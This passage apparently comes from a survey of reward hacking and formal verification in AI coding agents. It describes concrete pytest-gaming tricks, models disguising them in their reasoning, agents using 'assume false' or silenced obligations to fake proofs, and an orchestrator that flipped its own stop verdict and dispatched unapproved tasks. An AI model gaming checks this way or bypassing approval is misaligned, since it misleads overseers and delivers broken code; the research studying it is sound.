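In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained models in that situation. Their leaky evaluator runs pytest, a common test program for Python, together with the model's own code and files, which allows three tricks that work on any task. A program can end the test run with a success signal before pytest records a failure. It can return an object that counts as equal to everything. It can also include a pytest configuration file that reports failed tests as passed. A strict evaluator blocks all three by running the solution in a separate process and comparing its output as text. The team used the leaky evaluator for the reward and the strict one only to audit the results.

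They trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters for 500 steps on 1,461 hard contest problems and held back another 163. In one setting, the prompt described the tricks. For all four models, the leaky pass rate rose during training while the strict pass rate stayed near zero, so almost all the apparent progress was gaming. Prompts that prohibited the tricks delayed and reduced gaming but did not prevent it. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, a strict prompt nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on contest problems, but that experiment did not train the model. In training, a prohibition only makes a trick rarer at the start, and each time the model uses the trick anyway, the reward makes it more common.

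In the other setting, the training prompt did not mention the tricks. The models had instead read synthetic documents about testing software, which described the tricks and called them misaligned. All four models still learned to game the evaluator. When they gamed it, the two Qwen models hid or disguised the trick in their written reasoning about 30% of the time, while Gemma and Llama did so nearly always.

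This experiment favours gaming by design, because small models rarely solve hard contest problems and the team made sure they knew the tricks. It shows that the mechanism works in practice, but doesn't measure how often ordinary training goes wrong. The gap between the evaluators also misses some gaming, because the strict evaluator uses the same test inputs and so accepts stored answers. In the second setting, the Qwen models' strict passes came mainly from such answers.

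### From one agent to another

Hu and colleagues then tested whether other agents would adopt the tricks. As reference material, they gave untrained agents passing programs that two of the trained models had written for other tasks. The untrained agents' weights did not change, so any effect came from imitation.

One of the two trained models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, gamed the tests mainly through the pytest configuration file. Claude Opus 4.7 gamed the tests in 51.5% of its own submissions after seeing three of Qwen's programs, and in 84.9% after seeing ten. The corresponding rates were 69.1% and 76.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 15.1% and 17.4% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.5 stayed below 1%, but when it could revise failed programs after reading the test reports, it gamed 14.5% of those tasks with three examples. The other trained model, Gemma 3 12B, usually ended the test run. This method spread much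 less to other models, probably because a bare exit command has no obvious purpose, while a configuration file looks like a normal part of a test setup.

A trick can also outlast the agent that introduced it. Suppose that each agent in a chain sees k passing programs from the agent before it, and that a small share x of them are gamed. The chance of seeing a gamed one is then about kx. Let θ be the chance that an agent copies the trick after seeing it once, and u the chance that it passes without one. The gamed share of its passing programs is about

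kθx / u,

so gaming spreads if kθ/u is greater than 1. With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, gaming grows when u is 0.4 (the factor is 1.25) and dies out when u is 0.8 (0.625). The experiments broadly agree. On the full set of tasks, honest solutions usually diluted the gamed ones, but on hard tasks gaming persisted in several chains. As in training, the trick does best where honest success is rare.

A separate reviewing agent blocked most programs that gamed the leaky evaluator. Most reviewers became more lenient when they could see that a program had passed the evaluator, and even the best reviewers rejected some genuine solutions.

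Learning to game a reward may also affect a model's behaviour outside coding. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found that models which learned to game production coding environments became more broadly misaligned. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) followed this up outside production training and claim only "some" of the effect in their title. If the effect is general, a faulty reward can do harm beyond letting wrong programs through. Hu and colleagues measured only tricks in code, so their results neither support nor weaken this finding.

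### Paying for proofs

When the reward requires a proof of a full specification, a model can't earn it with a program that only stores the answers to a few tests. Early systems used proof checkers without retraining the model. AlphaVerus (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2025), for example, ran a self-improvement loop that kept the programs a proof checker accepted and used them to help produce better ones.

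Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, use the checker for the reward itself. They had to solve two problems. If every attempt at a proof fails, a pass-or-fail reward gives the model nothing to learn from. The model can also pass by changing the specification or by assuming what it should prove. Their score for a submission is

score = Ω − 1 (if the audit fails) − 3 (if the program assumes what it should prove) + 2 (if the proof is complete and honest).

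Here Ω is the weighted share of the task's proof obligations that the program meets, from 0 to 1. The team fixes the list of obligations before the model starts, so the model can't raise Ω by adding easy ones. The audit compares the submitted specification with the original and searches for commands that skip a proof.

Two logged episodes show what the checker alone would have rewarded. In the first, the model was adding a missing loop invariant but then submitted an essentially empty program, which the checker accepted because there was nothing left to prove. The model's reasoning shows no sign of a plan to cheat. The submission scored −0.6 with the audit. Without it, the slip would have earned the full reward, and training would have made it more common.

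In the second episode, the specification was impossible to satisfy. It required a whole number whose square lies strictly between two given numbers, and no such number exists for 4 and 8. The model worked this out, wrote `assume false`, and passed the checker. It scored 1 − 1 − 3 = −3, but would have scored 3 on the checker's verdict alone. On its next turn, it considered whether a differently worded assumption would get through.

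The team compared ways of training a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs written by people. In one task the model adds a proof to correct code, and in the other it writes both. The percentages of held-out tasks with an accepted proof were:

| Training | Proof only | Code and proof |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 66.1 |
| Imitating reference proofs | 60.9 | 53.2 |
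| Pass-or-fail reward | 75.2 | 71.0 |
| Graded reward | 76.7 | 93.5 |

Partial credit made a large difference when the model had to write the code as well as the proof. All the trained models' figures are somewhat inflated, because the team used the same held-out tasks to pick the best version of each model and to report its results. On the tasks that required both code and proof, the two reward-trained models also had help from a separate model trained to write proofs. Without that help, the model trained with partial credit reached 88.7%.

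On SWE-Proof, where specifications describe fixes to real Python projects, the reported rate for code and proof rose from 56.3% to 100%. This result is less certain because the 56.3% may come from a smaller sample than the 109 held-out tasks. No whole number of tasks out of 109 gives that percentage, but 18 out of 32 would.

Before training, between 10% and 45% of submissions on DafnyBench failed the audit, depending on the model's size. For the largest model, the rate fell to nearly zero. Some of the early failures were honest mistakes, such as rewriting a loop that the model should have left alone. The fall suggests that the penalties worked. But the pass-or-fail run also rewarded only proofs that passed the audit, so the comparison doesn't show what a model would learn without an audit. The audit also checks only for the evasions on its list, a limit that Ma and colleagues acknowledge.

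### Gaming an untouched specification

Tan's experiments show what can happen when the model does not change the specification but the specification is weak. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 618 contest problems in Dafny from the vericoding benchmark and held back 265. A verified program received a reward of 1, and a program that only compiled received 0.1. Programs that changed the specification or contained `assume false` received 0.

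The mean reward on the held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Under the scoring rule, a mean of 0.581 implies that between 53% and 58% of the programs passed, where the lower figure assumes that every unverified program compiled. The submissions became short and repetitive, so Tan inspected five problems from the log. One specification required only that the result be at least zero, and the model returned 0 every time. Another included a helper function that computes the answer, and the model called it.

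For a user, the program that returns 0 is useless, but the one that calls the helper function gives the right answer. It is a problem only if the aim is to teach the model to write algorithms. Five problems are far too few to estimate how much of the gain came from weak specifications.

Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks that had passed the benchmark's quality checks, and kept 1,149 with reasonably faithful and nontrivial specifications. On these, the mean reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The model may have produced no verified programs by the end, since it would score 0.097 if 97% of its programs compiled and none passed. Part of the drop reflects harder problems, because the filter also removed the easiest ones. A larger model, which could revise each program up to three times using the checker's messages, went from 5.4% to 31.1% verified during training.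 Tan changed the model and the procedure together, so their effects can't be separated.

A model that writes its own specification can earn the reward even more easily, by writing a weak one. In *Re:Form*, the Veri-Code Team (2025) trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to write Dafny specifications for existing code. The models learned to satisfy the checker with weak specifications, so the team added a "subset reward" that compares each specification with a reference. *SpecRL* (2026) gives zero reward for trivial specifications such as `ensures true`. Without this rule, a trivial specification that passes could earn more than a serious one whose proof fails, and the model would learn to stop writing serious ones.

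### What a formal reward leaves open

If the specification is frozen and the checker is sound, a program that violates the specification earns no reward for a completed proof, which rules out many ways of gaming the reward. But the model can still exploit any weakness in the specification, and Tan concludes that reward design has moved "into the formal artifact". Developers therefore have to check specifications before training as carefully as they would tests.

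A good specification can also apply to the wrong program. In SWE-Proof, the agent proves statements about a small Python program that represents the required behaviour, not about the project's own code. In a further experiment, Ma and colleagues also asked for a patch to the project and rewarded it separately, using hidden tests. In the last evaluation, 87.2% of the small programs were verified, but only 72.5% of the patches passed the tests. So in at least 14.7% of the tasks, the agent had a valid proof but a patch that failed the tests.

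A weak specification usually lets the model earn undeserved reward only on its own task. A bug that makes the checker accept false proofs would, like the pytest configuration file, earn reward on every task. Even if the model found the bug very rarely, training would then make it exploit the bug more often. Hu and colleagues recommend judging final programs with an evaluator that doesn't share the weaknesses of the one used for the reward. For proofs, a second checker could serve as that evaluator.

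## Case reports of verified software written by agents

Benchmarks and training runs use tasks that researchers chose for measurement. During 2026, several teams had agents write or verify software of the kind people use, such as encryption libraries, and published accounts of the work. An account of one project can show that a certain failure happens, but not how often. Nobody counts the comparable projects, teams choose which ones to publish, and a fault is reported only if some check found it.

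### Security software in Ada/SPARK

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of security programs that agents wrote in SPARK, a subset of Ada designed for formal proof. SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, passes proof obligations to automatic solvers, as Dafny does. The agents ran on GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8. A supervisor gave general direction and reviewed the results but wrote no code, contracts or proofs. GNATprove proved all 49,280 obligations for about 78,000 lines of code.

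That total combines two different guarantees. Absence of run-time errors means the program never overflows a number, reads outside an array or uses a value before setting it. A sorting function that returns its input unchanged can meet this standard. Functional correctness means the result matches a mathematical model of what the program should compute. For X25519, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, GNATprove proved that the code performs the prescribed multiplication in arithmetic modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19. For every communication protocol and every post-quantum scheme (encryption or signatures meant to withstand quantum computers), it proved only the absence of run-time errors.

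| Part | What GNATprove proved | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| Hash functions, AES encryption, X25519 | Functional correctness | 34,820, shared with the next row |
| Post-quantum schemes | No run-time errors | Included above |
| TLS and Matrix messaging client | No run-time errors | 3,496 |
| Certificate authority | Correct parsing, otherwise no run-time errors | 2,696 |
| IKEv2, for private networks | No run-time errors | 2,039 |
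| SSH, for remote login | No run-time errors | 1,190 |
| Hash map | Functional correctness | 5,039 |

A person wrote the hash map and its contracts, so about a tenth of the obligations don't concern agent-written code at all.

A junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable implementation and proof of FrodoKEM, one of the post-quantum schemes, while the agent needed about six hours of supervision. Philipp estimates that using the agent reduced human time by a factor of 20 to 40, depending on whether one counts review and writing the agent's instructions, but calls the comparison illustrative because it rests on this one case.

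### An encoder that was right for one size

FrodoKEM also contained one of the two most instructive faults. Its encoder stores a secret message in a table of 64 numbers. The smallest size of the scheme has a 128-bit message, so each number must hold two bits. The larger sizes have 192-bit and 256-bit messages, which require three and four bits per number.

The agent's encoder used two bits per number for every size. Given a 192-bit message that begins 101101, it should have split the first six bits into 101 and 101, but it split them into 10, 11 and 01. At two bits each, the 64 numbers can hold only 128 of the 192 bits.

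None of this is a run-time error, since every number stays in range and every array access is valid. GNATprove had proved only the absence of run-time errors for FrodoKEM, so it reported no problem. The specification left out the requirement that, for every size, the i-th number encodes the i-th group of B bits, where B is the width that the standard sets for that size. Philipp calls the episode a correct proof of a wrong specification, but it is more accurate to call the specification incomplete.

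Known-answer tests, which pair published inputs with the exact outputs a correct program must produce, caught the fault. The encoder passed the tests for the smallest size but failed those for the larger ones, so a developer who had tested only the smallest size would have missed the fault even with a complete set of proofs.

### Two fields in the wrong order

In SSH, two computers begin by agreeing on a shared secret K and computing H, a fingerprint of their whole exchange. From these, each side derives several keys. The standard, RFC 4253, prescribes

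key = HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id),

where ‖ joins pieces of data end to end, X is a letter that differs for each key, and session_id is the H of the first exchange. The agent's program instead computed

key = HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session_id).

Swapping K and H doesn't change the number of bytes hashed, so it can't cause a run-time error, and GNATprove proved every obligation. The opening handshake with OpenSSH, a widely used SSH program, also appeared to work, because at that stage the server proves its identity by signing H, which doesn't involve the derived keys. Then both sides switched to encryption. They had the same K and H, but hashing them in a different order gives an unrelated result, so the two sides held different keys and the first encrypted packet decrypted to nonsense.

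This error would have been hard to find without testing against an independent program, because two copies of the agent's program would have derived the same wrong keys and communicated normally.

The missing property is the first formula above, written as a postcondition. GNATprove could have checked the code against it if someone had copied the formula correctly from the standard. But an agent that had misread the standard would probably have put the same mistake into the postcondition. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish their specifications in machine-readable form, so the agent would not have to copy the formula itself.

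In both cases the agent violated a written standard without violating any contract. Philipp tested all the protocols against other implementations, but the only outside check on some of the cryptographic schemes was the published test values. The agents also wrote many of the tests, which nobody audited separately, so similar faults may remain.

### Obligations that the agent silenced

When the agent could not prove some obligations in an early version of another post-quantum scheme, it told the verifier to assume them and reported success. Philipp noticed this in review and added a rule against it to the agent's standing instructions. The agent stopped doing this, but later it excluded many stretches of code from verification, which also hid the failures.

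The rule banned one technique but did not remove the reason for using it. Banning all exclusions would not work either, because some code, such as networking code, legitimately has to be excluded. Philipp therefore relies on human review to distinguish legitimate exclusions from illegitimate ones. The review caught these episodes, but the report does not cover how often the agent tried or whether any attempt went unnoticed.

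### Timing and other properties outside functional proof

Suppose a program checks a secret code of 16 bytes by comparing it with the user's entry one byte at a time, stopping at the first difference. Its answer is always right, so it satisfies the postcondition "return true exactly when all 16 bytes match". But the check takes slightly longer when the first byte is correct. An attacker who can measure this needs at most 256 attempts to find each byte, or 4,096 in total. Without the timing, the attacker might have to try all 256¹⁶ codes, a 39-digit number.

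An ordinary postcondition relates inputs to outputs, so it cannot exclude this program, just as it could not exclude the slow but correct algorithms in the proof-checked benchmarks. Philipp instead ran two testing tools. TIMECOP flags branches and memory accesses that depend on secret data, and dudect compares measured running times statistically. The agent could not finish until its code passed both. These tests can miss a leak, and they covered only some of the schemes. For example, Philipp lists timing results for AES and FrodoKEM but none for the signature scheme ML-DSA.

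Other requirements had no automatic check. The collection includes a messaging client with its own windows and video, and no proof obligation covers whether the display is smooth or the program is well structured. The agent copied the FrodoKEM code for each size instead of writing it once with the size as a parameter, and GNATprove accepted the copies.

### Proofs about compiled code

GNATprove verifies only source code, so the guarantees for Philipp's project also depend on the unverified compiler, the operating system's source of random numbers, and the network code working correctly.

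Proving statements about the finished machine code removes the need to trust the compiler. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives this as a reason for verifying x86 binaries directly. The approach also works for any programming language and for hand-written machine code, but it adds a formal model of the processor to the trusted base.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. For this purpose, each library has small test programs that pass an input to some of its functions. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику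 для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the project, the team automatically converted these existing tests into formal specifications. Simplified, the statement for a test program t is

for every input x smaller than 64 MB, t(x) exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

Claude wrote proofs that 239 fuzz-test entry points do not crash, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs total about 180 million lines for the proof checker Rocq, according to OpenNET, or roughly 33 lines for each machine instruction.

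Starting from existing tests kept Claude from choosing an easier property, because people had decided what to test before the project began. Trying to prove the properties also uncovered hundreds of bugs that years of fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

The proofs apply only to single-threaded test programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design much less common than those in ordinary PCs and phones, and to a model of Linux rather than Linux itself. They don't cover larger inputs, library functions that the tests never call, or programs that call the same functions differently. In some cases Claude had to repair the library first, so the proofs don't cover the version people had already installed.

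A library that never crashes can still give incorrect results. For example, a decompression library that returned an empty file for every input would satisfy the specification above if the test contained no assertion about the output. For one component, the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format, Claude also proved that the code agrees with the published standard. That result is much stronger, but it covers one program rather than 123 libraries.

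In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) proved the kind of property that Philipp's protocols lacked. Their agents verified the machine code of libsignal, the reference implementation of the encryption protocol used by the messaging app Signal. One theorem establishes forward secrecy, meaning that an attacker who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. The proofs contain about 6.5 million lines of Lean. They depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that a user has to trust, which is 0.4% as much text but still a lot to read carefully.

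In both projects, people had written nearly all the code being verified. The results are therefore good evidence that agents can write proofs on a large scale, but much weaker evidence that specifications constrain the code agents write.

### A pipeline that distrusts its own solver

Verus, Dafny and GNATprove rely on large automatic solvers instead of a small kernel like Lean's. To prove an obligation, Verus uses the solver z3 to search for values that would make it false. If z3 finds some, anyone can substitute them into the obligation to confirm that it is false. If z3 returns "unsatisfiable", meaning that no such values exist, there is nothing to inspect, so a bug in z3 can make Verus accept an incorrect program.

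In a second project, Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, had agents build a pipeline that accepts such an answer only with a certificate, a record of the reasoning that separate programs can check. A small example has four conditions on x and y, each of which is either true or false:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

No choice of values satisfies all four conditions. The certificate has two steps. The first states that x must be true and cites conditions 1 and 2. If x were false, condition 1 would force y to be true, and condition 2 would fail. The second step states that the conditions contradict each other and cites the first step and conditions 3 and 4. Since x is true, condition 3 forces y to be true, and condition 4 fails. The checker only follows the citations without searching, so it can be small enough to verify.

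For most kinds of certificate, the agents wrote two checkers, one in the proof assistant Isabelle and a faster one in Rust, and verified the Rust one with Verus. The pipeline certified all 3,726 solver answers that Verus needed for 20 Rust packages. These included the answers used to verify the checkers themselves, so trusting the checkers no longer requires trusting the solver z3. Another program recomputed the last stage of Verus's translation from code into solver questions and compared its results with Verus's.

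The perfect score covers three checkers and 17 example packages from Philipp's own projects, so it doesn't predict how well the pipeline would work on other people's code. The earlier stages of the translation are also still assumed to be correct. Philipp knows of three bugs there that let Verus accept false statements, although the checkers don't use the features involved.

People reviewed only the specifications, about 5,000 of the more than 130,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust. The agents' own evidence was unreliable. One specification defined the meaning of the language that Verus translates into. It failed four of six rounds of review by other agents, although the program built on it had reported complete success every time. In one round, the reviewer constructed a false statement that passed the whole pipeline because two components read the same unusual symbol differently.

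To test the defences, an agent then planted known defects. The verified checkers rejected all five false certificates, but the tools that checked the agents' work missed two of three changes to a protected specification and all seven meaningless tests, such as one that compares a file with itself. In another attack, the checker correctly rejected a proof, but an altered output function, whose body Verus had not verified, printed that the proof had been verified. After repairs, the tools stopped every attack on the list, but this doesn't show how they would handle new ones.

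The pipeline handles assumptions and exclusions better than the Ada/SPARK project did. Each program has a list of everything that remains unproved, with a reason for each item, and an automatic check fails if the code and the list differ. Legitimate exclusions can stay, but an agent can't quietly add another as long as the check works. The check runs under the same user account as the agents, so an agent could disable it.

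A specification can also be too weak. The specification for the simplest checker requires every proof the checker accepts to be valid but hardly restricts what it rejects, so a checker that secretly rejected certain valid proofs would satisfy it. Philipp concedes that only a person who reads the specification can close such a gap.

### The same faults in human-built systems

The certificates also exposed errors in tools that verification researchers had used for years. Philipp's agents found defects in five solvers and three proof checkers. One checker, drat-trim, reads −010 as −8, because a leading zero can mark a number written in base 8. It therefore treated two unrelated conditions as contradictory and accepted a proof of something false. A new solver, Sundance, ignored the commands that withdraw a condition. When the input stated "x = 1", withdrew it, and then stated "x = 2", Sundance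 reported a contradiction and supplied a valid proof, but for a different problem from the one in its input.

Verified software had similar weaknesses long before agents wrote any. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for faults in three systems that researchers had built and verified by hand, and found 16. Eleven were in the thin layer of code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, two were in specifications, and three were in the verification tools.

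Several closely resemble the agents' faults. One server treated each network read as a complete request and crashed when a request arrived in pieces. Like the swapped SSH fields, this error was in how the program interacted with the outside world, which its proof didn't cover. The server could also run out of stack memory in code generated from a verified program, much as GPT 6 Astra's verified compression program did nine years later.

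The specification of IronFleet, one of the three systems, had a fault: it didn't require the server to handle repeated requests correctly. If a client asks a server to add 1 to a counter, receives no reply and sends the request again, the server should recognise the duplicate and add 1 only once. IronFleet did this, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, the system still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, since their definition of correct behaviour didn't include this guarantee. A user who assumed that the proof covered repeated requests would still have been misled.

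More alarmingly, IronFleet's build tool read the verifier's first message, which reported no errors, but ignored a second one reporting that the solver had crashed. As a result, the tool accepted every program while the solver was crashing, including one that asserted "false". The effect was the same as that of the altered output function in Philipp's attack, although no agent had tried to deceive anyone.

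Weak specifications, unverified connections and faulty tools therefore also occur in verified software written by people. Agents add a tendency to remove an obstacle instead of solving the problem, as with the silenced proof obligations. They also produce a large volume of code that nobody reads, whereas the people who wrote the proofs for the older systems knew the programs well.

The older studies also offer evidence that the proofs help. Fonseca and colleagues searched for errors in the verified protocols, the most intricate part of each system, and found none. They counted 12 protocol errors in a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are larger and have many more users. They also cite an earlier study that tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, of which 11 were in CompCert, a compiler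 with a formal proof. That study likewise concluded that verification reduces the number of bugs but doesn't replace testing.

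## Surveys and repository studies of specifications in everyday use

In everyday work, the specification that a coding agent receives is usually a text file. In spec-driven development, people and agents write this file before the code. Typically, the agent drafts the file in conversation with a developer, who corrects it, and the agent then plans and writes the code from it. GitHub's Spec Kit, Amazon's Kiro and OpenSpec are popular tools for this. In Kiro, the developer works through a requirements document, a design document and a list of tasks.

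Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, distinguishes three levels of the practice. At the lowest level, the team uses the specification only for the task at hand. At the next, the team keeps the specification and updates it as the feature changes. At the highest, people edit only the specification, and the agent regenerates the code from it.

These files differ from formal specifications even when they look structured. Kiro writes its acceptance criteria in a fixed pattern, so one might read "GIVEN a user who has been inactive for 30 minutes, WHEN the user opens a page, THEN the system asks for the password again". That criterion leaves open whether a page that refreshes itself in the background counts as activity. Like other prose, the file affects the agent only as part of the prompt unless somebody turns it into tests. Böckeler generated code several times from one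 specification and got different programs, so she kept making the specification more specific to get repeatable results.

### What practitioners report

*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) combines 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments, interviews with 21 practitioners, and SpecMine, a corpus of 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public GitHub repositories. 92% of the files first appeared in 2026. One automatic app generator created 13,749 of the repositories.

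For closer analysis, the team selected 266 repositories with at least ten stars, an open-source licence and ten or more commits (saved changes) to their specifications. About three-quarters of the repositories that met the first two conditions failed the third. Some of those had probably only just started, but sustained use is much rarer than the size of the corpus suggests.

Most practitioners said that specifications made agents more reliable. They reported less debugging and rework, and said agents could take on larger tasks with less supervision. But they couldn't separate these effects from improvements in the models over the same months, and a few saw no benefit. One team on Reddit that had used the method for months couldn't prove that its code had improved. It also found that runs with specifications used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long. Many interviewees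 described using specifications as trading more planning for less rework. The interviewees had volunteered, so they were probably more enthusiastic than most developers.

Most also said that the code and the specification had diverged, which can happen in two ways. Suppose a specification sets a session to expire after 30 minutes. If the agent writes 60, it has departed from the specification, which Agarwal and colleagues call implementation drift. If the team later decides on 60 and changes only the code, the specification has gone stale, which they call spec decay. The mismatch looks the same in both cases, so a check can find it, but a person has to decide whether to correct the code or the specification.

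Practitioners mostly compared code with its specification when they finished a change. Those who wanted to catch the two diverging later built their own checks, such as scheduled reviews by an agent. These checks were costly and not very reliable, and one tool maker's verification command worked about half the time. Nearly all participants relied on tests that agents had written, and only some also read the code. Most of those who used tools built by others read only part of the specification or had another agent review it.

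The repositories give only indirect evidence of decay. About 81.5% of the specification files have a single recorded commit, but this is weak evidence of neglect because OpenSpec moves the file for each finished change into an archive, where nobody is supposed to edit it, and the recorded history loses any commits made before the move. Implementation details are a better warning sign. A language model classified 1,000 of the specifications and found such details in 77.6% of them. Three-quarters of these name particular classes, functions, file paths or library versions, which a later clean-up of the code can change without changing the intended behaviour.

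### Instruction files and the code they describe

A feature's specification matters mainly while the agent builds or changes that feature. An instruction file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md matters for longer, because the agent reads it at the start of every session. Ghimire and Damian compared 3,602 of these files with the code in the 3,346 open-source projects they came from. They checked 41,090 statements about the location of a file or folder and 184 rules about which parts of a system may import which others.

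A program extracted the paths and looked for each in its repository. It couldn't find 5.3% of them, but many of those were examples or placeholders. After reviewing a sample, Ghimire and Damian estimated that 2.2% of all path statements were real errors. Slightly more than half of these had been wrong from the start, for example because they described a planned folder that nobody created. The rest had become outdated. Developers corrected 61% of outdated paths, usually in the same commit that moved the code. The study tracked the typical path for less than two months, though, so it provides little evidence about slower decay.

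The import rules were much less accurate. A language model translated each rule into a form that a program could test, and a person reviewed the translations. The program flagged 51 rules as already broken on the day developers wrote them, and closer review confirmed the 33 mentioned earlier, 18% of the total. The true share is probably higher, because reviewers also examined 40 rules that had passed and found violations of five. At that rate, about 16 of the 129 rules that passed throughout would also be broken, bringing the total to roughly a quarter of all rules.

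In 26 of the 33 confirmed cases, all the imports that broke the rule were older than the project's first instruction file. Many of these rules seem to describe the system the team wants. One project's file banned MUI, a user-interface library, and explained that the team was removing it, while the code still imported it in 132 places. By the end of the study, 74 imports remained. Most files give no such explanation, so an agent can't tell whether a rule describes the current code or a goal.

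Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file required one convention and all the existing code used another, such as `print` instead of a logging library. Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex (with GPT-6 Sol) then added a feature to each project. They followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

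An outdated specification can therefore strongly constrain an agent and harm the project. Xu and Wu think this happens because the specification file reaches the model as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output, and models learn to give tool output lower priority as a defence against malicious text. When they added one sentence to the user's instructions that gave existing code precedence over documentation and asked the agent to report conflicts, the agents followed the code in 91.4% of their choices.

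That sentence is appropriate when the file is out of date, as it always was in this experiment. But in the project that was removing MUI, the same sentence would direct the agent to keep importing the library. Ghimire and Damian suggest that files should state the goal, the current exceptions and the direction of change, which would give the agent what it needs in either situation.

### Turning instruction files into checks

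*ContextCov* enforces an instruction file by having a language model rewrite each passage as a separate rule and then write a check for it. A rule such as "never use npm run compile" becomes a program that intercepts the command before it runs. Rules about code become searches of the source files, and rules about dependencies become tests of the import graph. If a rule needs judgement, another model applies it but can only issue a warning.

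The test covered 12 open-source Python projects. The issues in the benchmark predate instruction files, so a model wrote a file for each project from its contributor guides and configuration. Real instruction files are probably vaguer. The tool made 788 checks from 665 passages, and 93 of those checks rely on a model's judgement. One passage can produce several checks, so these totals don't show how many rules have no check. For scikit-learn, 12 passages produced nine checks, so at least three passages produced none.

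The checks reported 5,435 violations in the projects' existing code. People examined 384 of these and confirmed 82.8%. At that rate, about 930 of the full set would be false alarms. Some arise because the tool is designed to interpret ambiguous rules strictly. It would treat "use pnpm" as a ban on every other package manager, even in folders where the developer didn't mean the rule to apply. The sample doesn't measure how many violations the checks missed.

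GPT-5.2 then attempted 300 repair tasks in these projects. When the instruction file was only included in the prompt, 67.0% of its patches passed every check. When the checks were run and the model had up to five rounds to correct its work, 88.3% passed, and the share of solved tasks rose from 53.0% to 57.3%. The gain in compliance is partly circular because the same checks provided the feedback and scored the patches. An agent that changed good code to satisfy a mistaken check would count as compliant.

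A third version, in which a language model criticised each patch, reportedly reached only 50.3% compliance. This figure is doubtful and may not come from the checks, because the paper gives the same count, 151 of 300 patches, for the critic's verdicts.

### A workflow that enforces its own rules

Some teams instruct the agent to enforce the rules itself instead of using a separate program. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) examined the logs of nine features they had built this way with Claude Code. The user had to approve each document before the next stage. One agent, the orchestrator, then assigned each task to another agent and listed the files that agent could change. After each block of tasks, the orchestrator compared the project folder with its earlier state and had to stop work if it found an undeclared change.

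The orchestrator recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks, but the check stopped the work in only four cases. Six of the 11 came from a program that synchronised files with the cloud, and only one came from an agent carrying out a task. In one case, the orchestrator logged a stop and seconds later ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the stop remained in the log, but the work continued. In another, a reviewing agent warned that nobody had approved four new tasks. The orchestrator edited the tasks and sent them out within two minutes without asking for approval.

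The agents that carried out the tasks mostly kept to their permitted files. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the lists of permitted files caused this. The evidence is also weak because the orchestrator wrote the log itself and the researchers were studying their own workflow. Five of the nine features were books, a research dossier or a paper, not software.

Böckeler had similar trouble with Spec Kit in 2025. The agent studied the existing code and wrote notes on its classes, then mistook the notes for new requirements and created the classes again. At other times, it followed an instruction too eagerly. Kiro turned a small bug into four "user stories" with 16 acceptance criteria, and Böckeler concluded that she would rather review code than so many documents. These tools have changed a lot since then, but the 2026 interviews include the same complaints about volume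 and departures from the specification.

### Specification quality and code quality

If specifications help, projects with better ones might have better code. Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, scored the specifications and plans of 114 open-source repositories on ten qualities, such as clarity, completeness and consistency. Each quality earned up to three points. The team then compared repositories that scored at least 23 with those that scored 18 or less. The code measures cover 100 repositories and the activity measures 109:

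| Measure (median) | Low scores | High scores | Cliff's δ | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs per 1,000 lines | 0.248 | 0.235 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines | 0.178 | 0.092 | −0.29 | −0.13 |
| Complexity per 1,000 lines | 162.3 | 137.2 | −0.42 | −0.21 |
| Share of commits that fix bugs | 20.4% | 11.8% | −0.33 | −0.21 |
| Contributors | 3 | 12.5 | +0.24 | +0.20 |

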